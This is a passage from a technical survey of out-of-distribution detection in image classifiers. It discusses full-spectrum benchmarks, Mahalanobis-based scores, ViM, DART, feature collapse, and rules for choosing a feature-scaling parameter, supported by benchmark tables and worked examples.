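In full-spectrum OOD detection, the ID test set includes familiar classes under covariate shift, and the detector should flag only new classes. Yang and colleagues built three benchmarks for this task, covering digits, objects and chest X-rays.

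The digit classifier was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. House numbers from SVHN, which are OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, count as ID here because they show the same ten digits, as do digits from scanned mail. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC against pictures of clothing was above 99% without these shifted images, but fell to 60.4% when they were included. The energy score had an even lower AUROC of 25.5% against pictures of letters, which means it usually ranked a digit as more atypical than a letter.

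Yang and colleagues also showed that a detector could score well on the ordinary digit test without using the images' content. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style, and modelled the distribution of these statistics across the training images. The resulting detector had an average AUROC above 99.7% on both near and far OOD data, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a detector can detect new classes.

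On the X-ray benchmark, the Mahalanobis score did much better than the logit-based scores. Its average near-OOD AUROC was 80.0%, compared with 21.7% for maximum softmax probability and 45.5% for energy. Yang and colleagues had tuned it on 54 CT scans from one of the two near-OOD sets, which helped somewhat. Even so, at the threshold that accepted 95% of the chest X-rays, it also accepted all 200 bone X-rays. The rejected chest X-rays, about 5% of the total, therefore scored higher than every bone X-ray. The most likely candidates are among the 375 chest X-rays that came from different sources than the training data.

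To reduce the influence of style, Yang and colleagues proposed the SEM score, which divides the probability density of the final features by the density of the first-layer statistics, much as RMD divides a class density by a background density. On the digit benchmark, SEM reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.5%, against 69.8% for the Mahalanobis score, but it led by only about two points on far OOD. Style and content must be independent for the division to remove style exactly. The reported results also involved fine-tuning the network. SEM also discards useful information when conditions have not changed. Without shifted images, its far-OOD AUROC on digits was 94.2%, while all the other detectors exceeded 98%.

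### MD, RMD and ViM on ImageNet

*OpenOOD v1.5* extended full-spectrum testing to ImageNet. To 45,000 ordinary test images, Zhang and colleagues added about 50,000 shifted images of the same classes:

- 10,000 from ImageNet-C, covering 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity
- 30,000 from ImageNet-R, which shows the classes in other styles, such as drawings
- 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs

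They also defined a smaller benchmark, ImageNet-200, with 200 of the classes. The table gives AUROCs from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026), averaged over five OOD test sets. The network is a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | ImageNet-200, ordinary | ImageNet-200, with shifted images | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, with shifted images |
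|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.4% | 61.4% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| Energy | 87.5% | 59.0% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| MD | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| RMD | 85.9% | 63.4% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
| ViM | 86.2% | 64.4% | 84.4% | 69.1% |

All five detectors got worse, so the problem is not specific to detectors that use feature geometry. ViM and RMD performed slightly worse than maximum softmax probability on the ordinary ImageNet-200 test, but slightly better when the test set included the shifted images. The Mahalanobis score's performance dropped the least, but it started far below the others.

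These averages understate the problem because about half of the ID images in the full-spectrum ImageNet test are unshifted. The AUROC for a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so the AUROC for the shifted images alone can be calculated from the table. It is about 51% for the Mahalanobis score, 56% for RMD and 55% for ViM. The drops are larger on ImageNet-200 partly because shifted images make up about four fifths of the ID set there. ImageNet-R covers exactly those 200 classes, so it stays at full size.

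The results also depend heavily on the OOD data. On ImageNet, ViM's AUROC fell only from 98.0% to 93.1% against textures, but from 65.5% to 45.9% against SSB-hard, whose new classes resemble the familiar ones. The 45.9% implies an AUROC of about 28% for the shifted images alone, which means that ViM ranked an image of a familiar class in changed conditions as more atypical than an image of a new class about 72% of the time.

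Changing how the classifier is trained can help, though this isn't an option for users who must leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that MOS, which groups the classes during fine-tuning, had the smallest drop in near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, from 72.9% to 66.2%. They also found that AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered images, raised full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% for maximum softmax probability and from 61.2% to 69.7% for SHE, a detector that compares features with stored class patterns.

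### The dispute over false alarms

*ImageNet-OOD* distinguishes two detection goals that differ in which shifted images count as OOD. In new-class detection, every image of a familiar class is ID, even if it is shifted. In failure detection, a shifted image is ID only if the classifier labels it correctly, so rejecting an image that the classifier would mislabel does not count as an error. The original evaluation of Generalized ODIN (2020), an earlier detector, treated all shifted images as OOD, including those the classifier labeled correctly.

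Zhang and colleagues favour new-class detection. They argue that a blurred dog is still a dog, and point out that a system that withholds its prediction after an alarm loses any correct answer the classifier would have given.

How much this loss matters depends on the classifier's accuracy in the new conditions. The ResNet-50 in *OpenOOD v1.5* labelled 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but 54.4% of the combined set. Given the sizes of the two parts, its accuracy on the shifted images alone must have been about 35%. Rejecting all the shifted images would have lost a correct answer in about a third of cases and prevented an error in the rest. The full-spectrum AUROCs therefore penalise many alarms that would count as successes in failure detection.

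Failure detection also has a drawback, because its definition of ID depends on the classifier. A blurred dog could be OOD for one network and ID for a better one, so detectors on different networks would be tested on different ID and OOD sets. Classifiers also misclassify ordinary images of familiar classes. The features of these images may be typical, so there is no particular reason to expect a feature distance to detect the errors.

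Whether a detector should flag familiar classes in changed conditions depends on how its alarms are used. If a biologist uses them to look for new species, alarms on blurred pictures of known species waste time. If an alarm makes a car slow down, dense fog may be a good reason to raise one.

### Weather alarms in driving scenes

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took the second view and counted fog, night, rain and snow as OOD. They did not test the Mahalanobis score or ViM, but their method also measures how unusual a feature is. They took features from foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of images) and estimated the features' density from driving scenes in ordinary conditions. Their density models included a normalizing flow and a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum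 of Gaussians, fitted here without class labels.

The best detectors recognised some conditions much more reliably than others. A normalizing flow on features from Grounding DINO, a model for finding objects in images, had an FPR95 of 4% for real snow but 35% for real rain. A Gaussian mixture on the same features had an FPR95 of 24% for snow and 60% for rain. Dense artificial fog was easier to detect than light fog. The mixture's FPR95 was 17% for dense fog and 79% for light fog.

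A Gaussian mixture on the features of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 detected dense fog with an AUROC of 92%, so a detector did not need a foundation model to react strongly to weather. Energy and a nearest-neighbour distance reached only 49% and 57%, but they were computed on a different network, one that labels each pixel of a street scene. The gap therefore does not show which score is better in general.

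Some methods rate inputs from changed conditions as more typical than unchanged ones. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tested CovariateFlow, a normalizing flow designed to detect covariate shift, on ImageNet-200 and a corrupted version of it. With log-likelihood as the score, the average AUROC was 25.8%, so corrupted images usually received higher likelihoods than clean ones. Another score from the same model had an average AUROC of 84.4% for changes in contrast but only 57.8% for changes in brightness.

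Keser and colleagues also checked whether their alarms identified images that a perception system handles badly. They trained pixel-labelling networks on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes, and ran them on scenes from India. They then kept only the images with the highest density under the Cityscapes training distribution. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

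| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Top 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Top 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Top 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Performance improved at every step for all three networks, which supports the case for a warning. But the gain was modest for the number of images discarded. Removing three quarters of them raised the ResNet-50 figure by less than six points, so many of those removed must have been nearly as easy as those kept.

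### Adapting to shifted test data

A detector could instead update its estimate of ID features during use. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed DART, which tracks the average ID feature and the average OOD feature as conditions change. DART needs no training data and does not change the classifier's weights.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can help. Suppose the centre of the OOD features lies at (0, −0.6), three standard deviations below the ID centre at (0, 0), so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. Fog then moves all features up by 0.4. The OOD centre is now at (0, −0.2), with a squared distance of 1 from the old ID mean, and the ID centre is at (0, 0.4), with a squared distance of 4. The Mahalanobis score now ranks the ID centre as more out-of-distribution than the OOD centre, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A detector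 that knew both new centres could still separate them.

DART has to find these centres without labels. It processes images in batches:

1. In the first batch, it uses maximum softmax probability to split the images into a provisional ID group and a provisional OOD group. The average feature of each group becomes that group's prototype.
2. In each later batch, it measures the Euclidean distances d₁ and d₂ from every feature to the ID and OOD prototypes. With the sign used here, the score is d₁ / (d₁ + d₂), which is near 0 at the ID prototype and near 1 at the OOD prototype.
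3. It splits the batch again at the score that best separates two groups, leaves out features far from their assigned prototype, and averages the rest.
4. It moves each old prototype part of the way towards the new average, so that one bad batch has a limited effect.

At regular intervals, DART compares its prototypes with a new split based on maximum softmax probability and swaps them if they appear reversed. It does this in several layers and averages the scores, because different kinds of corruption affect different layers. In one test, noise made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart mainly in the higher layers, while defocus did so in the lower ones.

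Lee, Yang and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption at the highest severity to both ID and OOD images. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on training statistics, including the Mahalanobis score and ViM, fell to an AUROC of around 50%. DART's AUROC was at least 9.0 points higher than the earlier detectors'. It also led by at least 5.1 points on clean images, so part of its advantage comes from using the test data rather than from handling corruption.

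These gains depend on strong assumptions about the test stream. ID and OOD images must arrive together, and the same change in conditions must affect both. The OOD images must also be similar enough for one average to represent them. Lee, Yang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a car, which may encounter an unfamiliar vehicle but not a satellite image. A public website that accepts any upload could receive both.

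The main experiments also used equal numbers of ID and OOD images in every batch, though the paper includes tests with other ratios. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of 200 contains two OOD images on average, which is very few for estimating a prototype. The splitting rule divides a batch into two groups even if it contains no OOD images.

If a car drives in and out of fog and meets only familiar objects, the clearest division in a batch may be between foggy and clear images. Because fog tends to lower the classifier's confidence, the check against maximum softmax probability could confirm the foggy group as OOD. DART would then produce the false alarms that full-spectrum detection is supposed to prevent.

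## 2025: The objection that feature distance measures the wrong thing

Mahalanobis detectors and ViM rely on unfamiliar inputs producing unusual features. In July 2025, Li and colleagues argued that training a classifier only on known classes gives no reason to expect this. Training favours features that separate the known classes from one another, but not features that separate them from other inputs. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks may therefore compute nothing that distinguishes a dog from a truck. The information needed to tell them apart can be lost by the penultimate layer, and a better distance measure cannot recover it.

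### Two inputs with one feature

Suppose a network classifies apples and bananas using only two features, redness and elongation. Most training apples have features near (0.9, 0.1) and most bananas near (0.1, 0.8). A photograph of a red ball also gives (0.9, 0.1). The ball has a seam and no stalk, but neither detail helps tell apples from bananas, so the network has not learned to encode either.

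A score computed from the penultimate layer is some function s of the feature z = f(x). If f(ball) = f(apple), then

s(f(ball)) = s(f(apple))

for every possible s. The Mahalanobis score gives both images the same distance to each class mean. ViM combines the residual with the logits, but z determines both, so the ViM scores are equal too. Only a detector that also uses earlier layers or the image itself could separate the two. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) had already described this problem under the name feature collapse.

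Mahalanobis distance can also produce the opposite error. If a few training apples are green, a new green apple is in-distribution, but its feature, about (0.1, 0.1), is far from both class means. The Mahalanobis score therefore ranks the apple as more atypical than the ball.

Partial overlap limits every detector in the same way. Suppose that a share q of OOD inputs has exactly the same distribution of features as ID inputs, and that a detector separates all the others perfectly. Its AUROC is then

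q × ½ + (1−q) × 1 = 1 − q/2,

and its FPR95 is 0.95q. With q = 20%, no score computed from these features can have an AUROC above 90% or an FPR95 below 19%.

This limit holds for any network, but Li and colleagues do not prove that q must be large, and existing theorems do not settle the matter. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that OOD detection can be unlearnable when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a learning algorithm for far OOD inputs, provided that they are more than a fixed distance from ID inputs. The overlap that Li and colleagues describe arises inside the network, even for inputs that hardly overlap as images, such as photographs of dogs and trucks, so only experiments can show how large it is.

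### Unusual features and another distribution

Even when features do not coincide, "is this feature far from the training features?" is a different question from "did this input come from another distribution?" Let p_in and p_out be the densities of ID and OOD features, and π the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | z) = π p_out(z) / (π p_out(z) + (1−π) p_in(z)).

The correct ranking of inputs depends on the ratio p_out(z)/p_in(z). The Mahalanobis score models only p_in, so it ranks inputs correctly only if some assumption about p_out holds, for example that OOD features are spread evenly over the whole space. RMD uses a ratio, but it fits both densities to training features. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that low density does not make an input OOD and that the likelihood ratio is the principled test.

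Li and colleagues illustrate the difference in one dimension, with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance from the true ID mean, |z|, has an AUROC of 85.5%, while z itself has 92.1%. A model that wrongly placed the ID mean at −100 would produce the better ranking, because the distance from −100 rises with z. A more accurate model of the training data can therefore be a worse detector.

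But the better ranking requires knowing which side the OOD data lie on. If their mean were −2 instead, the score z would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while |z| would still have 85.5%. For a user who knows nothing about the OOD inputs, distance from the training data is a reasonable choice, even though it is not the best score for any particular OOD dataset.

### Why generative models do not solve the problem

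A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, so it doesn't have to depend on features trained to separate classes. But it still estimates only p_in. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds gives each dog breed about a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Dogs then rank as more atypical than cats, which doesn't help detect other animals.

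Density also depends on how the data is recorded. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes which values have the highest density, although the images are the same. The ratio p_out/p_in does not change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor.

In their experiments, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often accurately reconstruct noisy texture images it had not trained on. When normalizing flows trained on photographs of faces assigned higher likelihoods to new faces, they did not consistently get better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

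Li and colleagues found the same conflict in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score. Using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they gradually replaced the tied covariance with the identity matrix. The model's fit to ID features steadily worsened, but its AUROC rose at every step on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. This does not show that the identity matrix is better in general, since low-variance directions are very useful for detecting some other OOD data.

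### Measuring the overlap

In the clearest example of overlap, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD class. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection the dogs' features lay almost entirely on top of the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Because the other two training classes were vehicles, the network could recognize cats without learning much about what distinguishes them from dogs.

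To estimate how much ID and OOD features overlap in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two and tested it on held-out examples of both. No real detector has such training data, so they call this classifier the Oracle. They count the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible error. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist. Even the Oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD data from the ID data.

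"Irreducible" is too strong for what this experiment measures. The Oracle is a linear classifier, so it can miss differences that a distance would detect. For example, if OOD features lie equally far out on both sides of the ID features, the Oracle's AUROC is about 50%, but the distance from the centre may separate the two groups well. A more flexible classifier might therefore give a lower estimate of the overlap.

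A second experiment measured how much irrelevant directions hurt the Mahalanobis score. Li and colleagues computed principal components from ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it brought the score nearly level with the Oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

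The useful directions differed between OOD datasets. For one transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it worse on textures and plants. RMD and ViM choose their directions from ID data alone, and on ImageNet-OOD both did worse than the Mahalanobis score with the selected components. On the transformers, they did barely better than the plain Mahalanobis score, or worse.

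### Information that a distance cannot find

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, distinguishes missing information from information that a detector cannot find. He shows that if ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector depends on the Mahalanobis length of the shift between their means, not its direction.

Detection can be much less accurate when the direction is unknown, because the other directions add noise, as they did in Ren and colleagues' simulation. If 512-dimensional OOD features differ from ID features by three standard deviations along one axis, a linear classifier that uses only that axis has an AUROC of about 98%, but the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of only about 58%.

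Balachandran found a gap of this kind in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. A supervised linear classifier separated the two datasets' features with an AUROC of 95.3%, so the features contained most of the information needed. The better of the Mahalanobis score and a nearest-neighbour distance reached only 63.5%. There was little to gain on easier data, such as house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 network, where the Mahalanobis score alone reached 99.9%.

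His paper also shows that a mistake in a benchmark can look like feature overlap. On a collection of scanned documents, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 55.5% for memos, which were labeled OOD. But the training data for both the classifier and the detector included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 93.7%.

### Changing the score or the training

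If an OOD input has the same feature as an ID input, adding the logits to the score cannot help. Combining the two may still help when feature-based and logit-based scores detect different OOD inputs. To test how often this happens, Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised maximum softmax probability score. The sum beat both components on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. ViM, which also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat the single scores either.

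Collecting more ID data can even make some detectors worse. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer on three classes. Such methods average predictions over many plausible sets of weights and treat disagreement between the sets as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. As the training data grew, the sets agreed more and detection got worse.

Outlier exposure trains the network itself to give every class the same probability on a chosen set of OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most OOD datasets but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes in changed conditions by more than 10%.

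Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another approach is to prevent feature collapse during training. A bi-Lipschitz constraint keeps the distance between two features within fixed multiples of the distance between their inputs, so different inputs cannot have the same feature. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduced collapse and could improve detection on simple tasks, but made the classifier less accurate on shifted data. A network that retains details the task does not need, such as the colour of a digit, can come to rely on them. The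 constraint also ties feature distances to input distances, and a dog may be closer to a cat in pixel values than one cat is to another.

### What broad pretraining preserves

The best reply to the objection is probably that a network pre-trained on varied images may keep many features that its final classes do not require. Benchmark results partly support this. In tests by Li and colleagues, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on 142 million images. Müller and Hein's length-scaled Mahalanobis score also lowered errors without changing the network.

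But the Oracle still had an error of more than 5% on the largest DINOv2 model. If the Oracle were the best possible detector, this error would correspond to q = 10% in the formula above. The best of six standard detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, RMD and ViM, performed worse than the Oracle on all 12 models in the scaling test.

Some gains from pretraining also occur because the network has already seen the test classes, as may have happened with ImageNet-O. Li and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's test images, had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

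In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining on narrow datasets, such as satellite images, pathology slides and playing cards. They proved that if a network is trained on images from a single domain and keeps only the information needed to predict the classes, its features will contain no information about the domain. A classifier of pathology slides, for example, would not encode that its input is a slide. The proof describes an ideal case because it assumes perfect compression and independence between domain and class features.

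The table gives their average AUROCs over ten datasets. The "same domain" column uses classes left out of training, and the "other domains" column uses images such as digits, street numbers and chest X-rays.

| Features | Detector | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained DINOv2 | Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Maximum softmax probability | 75.1% | 82.0% |
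| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 75.9% | 93.4% |
| Both | Pre-trained filter, then Mahalanobis | 76.1% | 99.0% |

Other domains were detected almost perfectly with the pre-trained features, and less well after fine-tuning on one domain. The collapse was far from complete, since the Mahalanobis score could not have reached 93.4% if the fine-tuned features had lost all information about the domain. The pre-trained features gave the worst results for new classes in the same domain. The two-stage detector in the last row uses the pre-trained features to reject images from other domains, then applies the Mahalanobis score to the fine-tuned features. It nearly solved the detection of other domains, but new classes remained about as hard to detect as before.

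Features learned without labels also have a limit. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* identifies conditions under which detection without labels must fail. One reason is that labels help define what counts as OOD. For example, the same bird photographs could be labeled by species or by habitat, and a known species in a new habitat belongs to a new class only if the labels are habitats. A detector that never uses the labels cannot distinguish these two cases.

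### Using an imperfect detector

*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* accepts that the detectors measure atypicality, but argues that distance from the training data is worth measuring because a network needs similar training examples to predict reliably. It proposes using the detectors to catch harmful changes in conditions rather than to find new classes. For a system that outlines polyps in medical images, the paper estimates that this use would cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

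A detector with known error rates can also help estimate a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a detector flags 90% of shifted inputs and 10% of ordinary ones, and it flags 30% of the inputs the classifier receives. If s is the share of shifted inputs, then 0.9s + 0.1(1−s) = 0.3, so s = 25%. If the classifier is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and 60% accurate on shifted ones, its overall accuracy should be about 86%.

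*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) develops this idea with an event tree, which lists possible conditions and outcomes with their probabilities. Its accuracy estimates were off by between 0.02 and 0.1 on average across five benchmarks. The method needs error rates that hold for the shifts encountered in use. If the detector flagged only 30% of a new kind of shifted input, the same calculation would estimate the share of shifted inputs at 25% when it was really 100%, and a classifier with 60% accuracy would appear to have 86%.

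## 2025 to 2026: Predicting from training features where the detectors work

The same detector can work well on one network and badly on another. Janiak and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score on 21 vision models, with ImageNet as the ID data, and its average FPR95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%. The classifier's accuracy predicted FPR95 poorly. A vision transformer with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while an EVA-02 model, also a transformer, had 80.2% accuracy and the worst FPR95, 56.5%.

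A user without OOD examples would like to predict such differences from the training features alone. Janiak and colleagues proposed a way to do this in an October 2025 preprint, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Two measurements of the training features

The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which features spread out around a typical point. It can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Points on a curved sheet of paper have three coordinates, for example, but a local dimension of two. To estimate it at a feature z, let rⱼ be the distance from z to its j-th nearest neighbour. Then

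m(z) = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ/rₖ) over j = 1, …, k).

Janiak and colleagues used k = 50 and averaged m(z) over the dataset. The formula works because the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as rᵐ if the features fill m dimensions evenly. The ratio rⱼ/rₖ is then about (j/k) to the power 1/m. Its logarithm, log(j/k)/m, averages about −1/m because log(j/k) averages about −1. The 25th neighbour is typically 71% as far away as the 50th in two dimensions, and 97% as far away in 20 dimensions.

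The second measurement describes how fast the eigenvalues of the tied covariance fall. After sorting them from largest to smallest, we can fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i.

With a slope s of −0.005, each eigenvalue is about 0.5% smaller than the one before. Over 768 dimensions, this makes the largest eigenvalue about 46 times the smallest.

Janiak and colleagues multiplied the local dimension, m, by the steepness of the slope, |s|. Models with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95, both for the Mahalanobis score and for its variants. In their conference slides, they report a correlation of −0.85, presumably negative because the slope is negative. They found the product after comparing more than a dozen measures on the same models, many of which are closely related, so the correlation may be weaker on new models.

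They first explain the pattern as a trade-off, arguing that a steep spectrum indicates compact classes and that detection needs compact classes when the local dimension is low. For example, a model with m = 20 and |s| = 0.004 has the same product as one with m = 10 and |s| = 0.008. But at a fixed local dimension, a lower product means a flatter spectrum, so the correlation implies that steepness hurts detection. The slope also doesn't measure how compact the classes are, since halving every sample's deviation from its class mean divides all the eigenvalues by four and leaves the slope unchanged.

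### Deviation size and inverse-variance weighting

Another explanation fits the correlation better. If δ = z − μₖ is a feature's deviation from the nearest class mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the product of two factors:

D² = |δ|² × W, with W = p₁/λ₁ + p₂/λ₂ + ….

Here pᵢ is the share of the squared length |δ|² that lies along eigenvector i. The first factor, |δ|², is the size of the deviation. The second, which Janiak and colleagues call the stretch, is the average inverse variance along the deviation's direction. In the two-dimensional cloud with Σ = diag(4, 0.04), the point (3, 0) has a size of 9 and a stretch of 0.25, so the product is 2.25. The point (0, 1) has a size of 1 and a stretch of 25, so the product is 25.

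Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of the ID scores splits exactly:

Var(log D²) = Var(log |δ|²) + Var(log W) + 2 Cov(log |δ|², log W).

The last term was usually negative. Long deviations tended to lie along high-variance directions, where they receive little weight, and this partly evened out the scores.

The spread of ID scores matters because the threshold has to accept 95% of them. If a few ID images score very high, the threshold rises and more OOD inputs fall below it. A steep spectrum makes the weights 1/λᵢ very unequal, so two ID deviations of the same length can get very different scores. This would explain why flatter spectra accompanied better detection.

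Janiak and colleagues checked the split by rotating the deviations at random, which changed the variation in stretch but not in size. When they gave every input the same shares pᵢ, the variation in stretch disappeared. Both results follow from the formula, so they confirm the algebra but do not show that less variation improves detection.

### Scaling feature lengths with β

Mahalanobis++, the method of Müller and Hein, scales every feature to length one, which removes one source of variation in the scores. Janiak and colleagues generalised this step to

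z / ‖z‖^β,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The scaled feature keeps its direction and has length ‖z‖^(1−β). The user then recomputes the class means and the tied covariance and applies the usual score. With β = 0 this is the plain Mahalanobis score, and with β = 1 it is Mahalanobis++. The table shows what happens to two features of length 10 and 40.

| β | Length of the first | Length of the second | Ratio |
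|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Values between 0 and 1 shrink the differences in length, and negative values increase them. Values above 1 reverse the order, so the longer of two features becomes the shorter.

The rule for choosing β uses only ID data:

1. For each β on a grid from −2 to 2, scale the features and compute m|s| on held-out training images.
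2. Average the products at the two ends of the grid.
3. Choose the β between the ends whose product differs most from that average.

On most models the product rises and then falls as β grows, so the rule is to use the β that maximizes it. On some vision transformers the product falls and then rises, and the rule is to use the β that minimizes it.

This appears to conflict with the comparison across models, where a low product accompanied good detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not determine the best β within one model. They relate the two curve shapes to the variance of log D², which rose with β on a vision transformer but fell on the BEiT v2 and CLIP models. They predicted this variance from the local dimension and the shape of the spectrum, fitting three coefficients separately for each model. The median rank correlation was still only 0.54,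 so the evidence for the rule is mostly its detection results.

The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD test sets, for the 12 models in the main comparison and for all 21.

| Detector | 12 models | 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| MD (β = 0) | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ (β = 1) | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| MD with chosen β | 35.3% | 37.2% |
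| RMD | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| RMD with chosen β | 35.8% | 37.3% |

On the 12 models, the chosen β improved on Mahalanobis++ by 0.7 points on average and beat both fixed settings on seven. The largest gain over the plain score was on a CLIP model, where FPR95 fell from 33.5% to 26.4%, but setting β = 1 gave 27.8%. On one EVA-02 model, the chosen β did worse than β = 1 (39.5% against 38.2%).

ViM performed almost the same as the others across all 21 models. It did much better than the chosen β on some of the nine additional models, including DINOv2 (28.9% versus 33.8%) and the EVA-02 model on which the plain score did worst (32.9% versus 50.6%).

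### Similar classes remain hard

The kind of OOD input mattered far more than the choice of β. In their slides, Janiak and colleagues separate the near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, from the far-OOD sets of plants, textures and varied photographs.

| Detector | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 59.0% | 20.6% |
| MD with chosen β | 57.8% | 20.2% |
| RMD with β = 1 | 57.8% | 21.7% |
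| RMD with chosen β | 57.5% | 21.4% |

With the chosen β, the Mahalanobis score missed about 58% of near-OOD images and 20% of far-OOD images. The rule lowered the near-OOD miss rate by 1.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap of almost 38 points between the two rates.

Averages over both groups can also hide a weakness of ViM. On NINCO, whose images Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for ImageNet objects, Janiak and colleagues found an average FPR95 over the 21 models of 51.5% for ViM, 46.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 42.8% for RMD. Over all five test sets, ViM still had the lowest average of the three.

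The slides list three limitations: all the experiments used vision models with ImageNet as the ID data, the chosen β was not the best on every OOD dataset, and each model gets only one β. The best β varied widely between OOD datasets, and a rule based only on ID data cannot adjust for this because it sets β before any OOD input arrives.

### Neural collapse and the ranking of detectors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked more broadly whether the training features can predict which type of detector will do best. They compared 22 scores on two networks, a VGG-13 trained from scratch in three different ways and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets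 into near, middle and far groups by distance in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

They used statistical tests to find groups of scores that they could not distinguish from the best one. On the VGG-13, energy and the largest logit did best on near OOD data, while scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did best as the data became more distant. The plain Mahalanobis score and the residual length reached the top group on far OOD data with one of the three training methods.

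The detectors ranked differently on the vision transformer. Several kinds of detector led on near OOD, including ViM and Mahalanobis++, while ViM and the residual alone were among the best on far OOD. In the middle group, the best score was usually the error of a nonlinear reconstruction of the features.

Mahalanobis++, which scales features to length one, beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on the VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the top group. On ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while the plain Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. A ranking from small datasets may therefore not hold on ImageNet.

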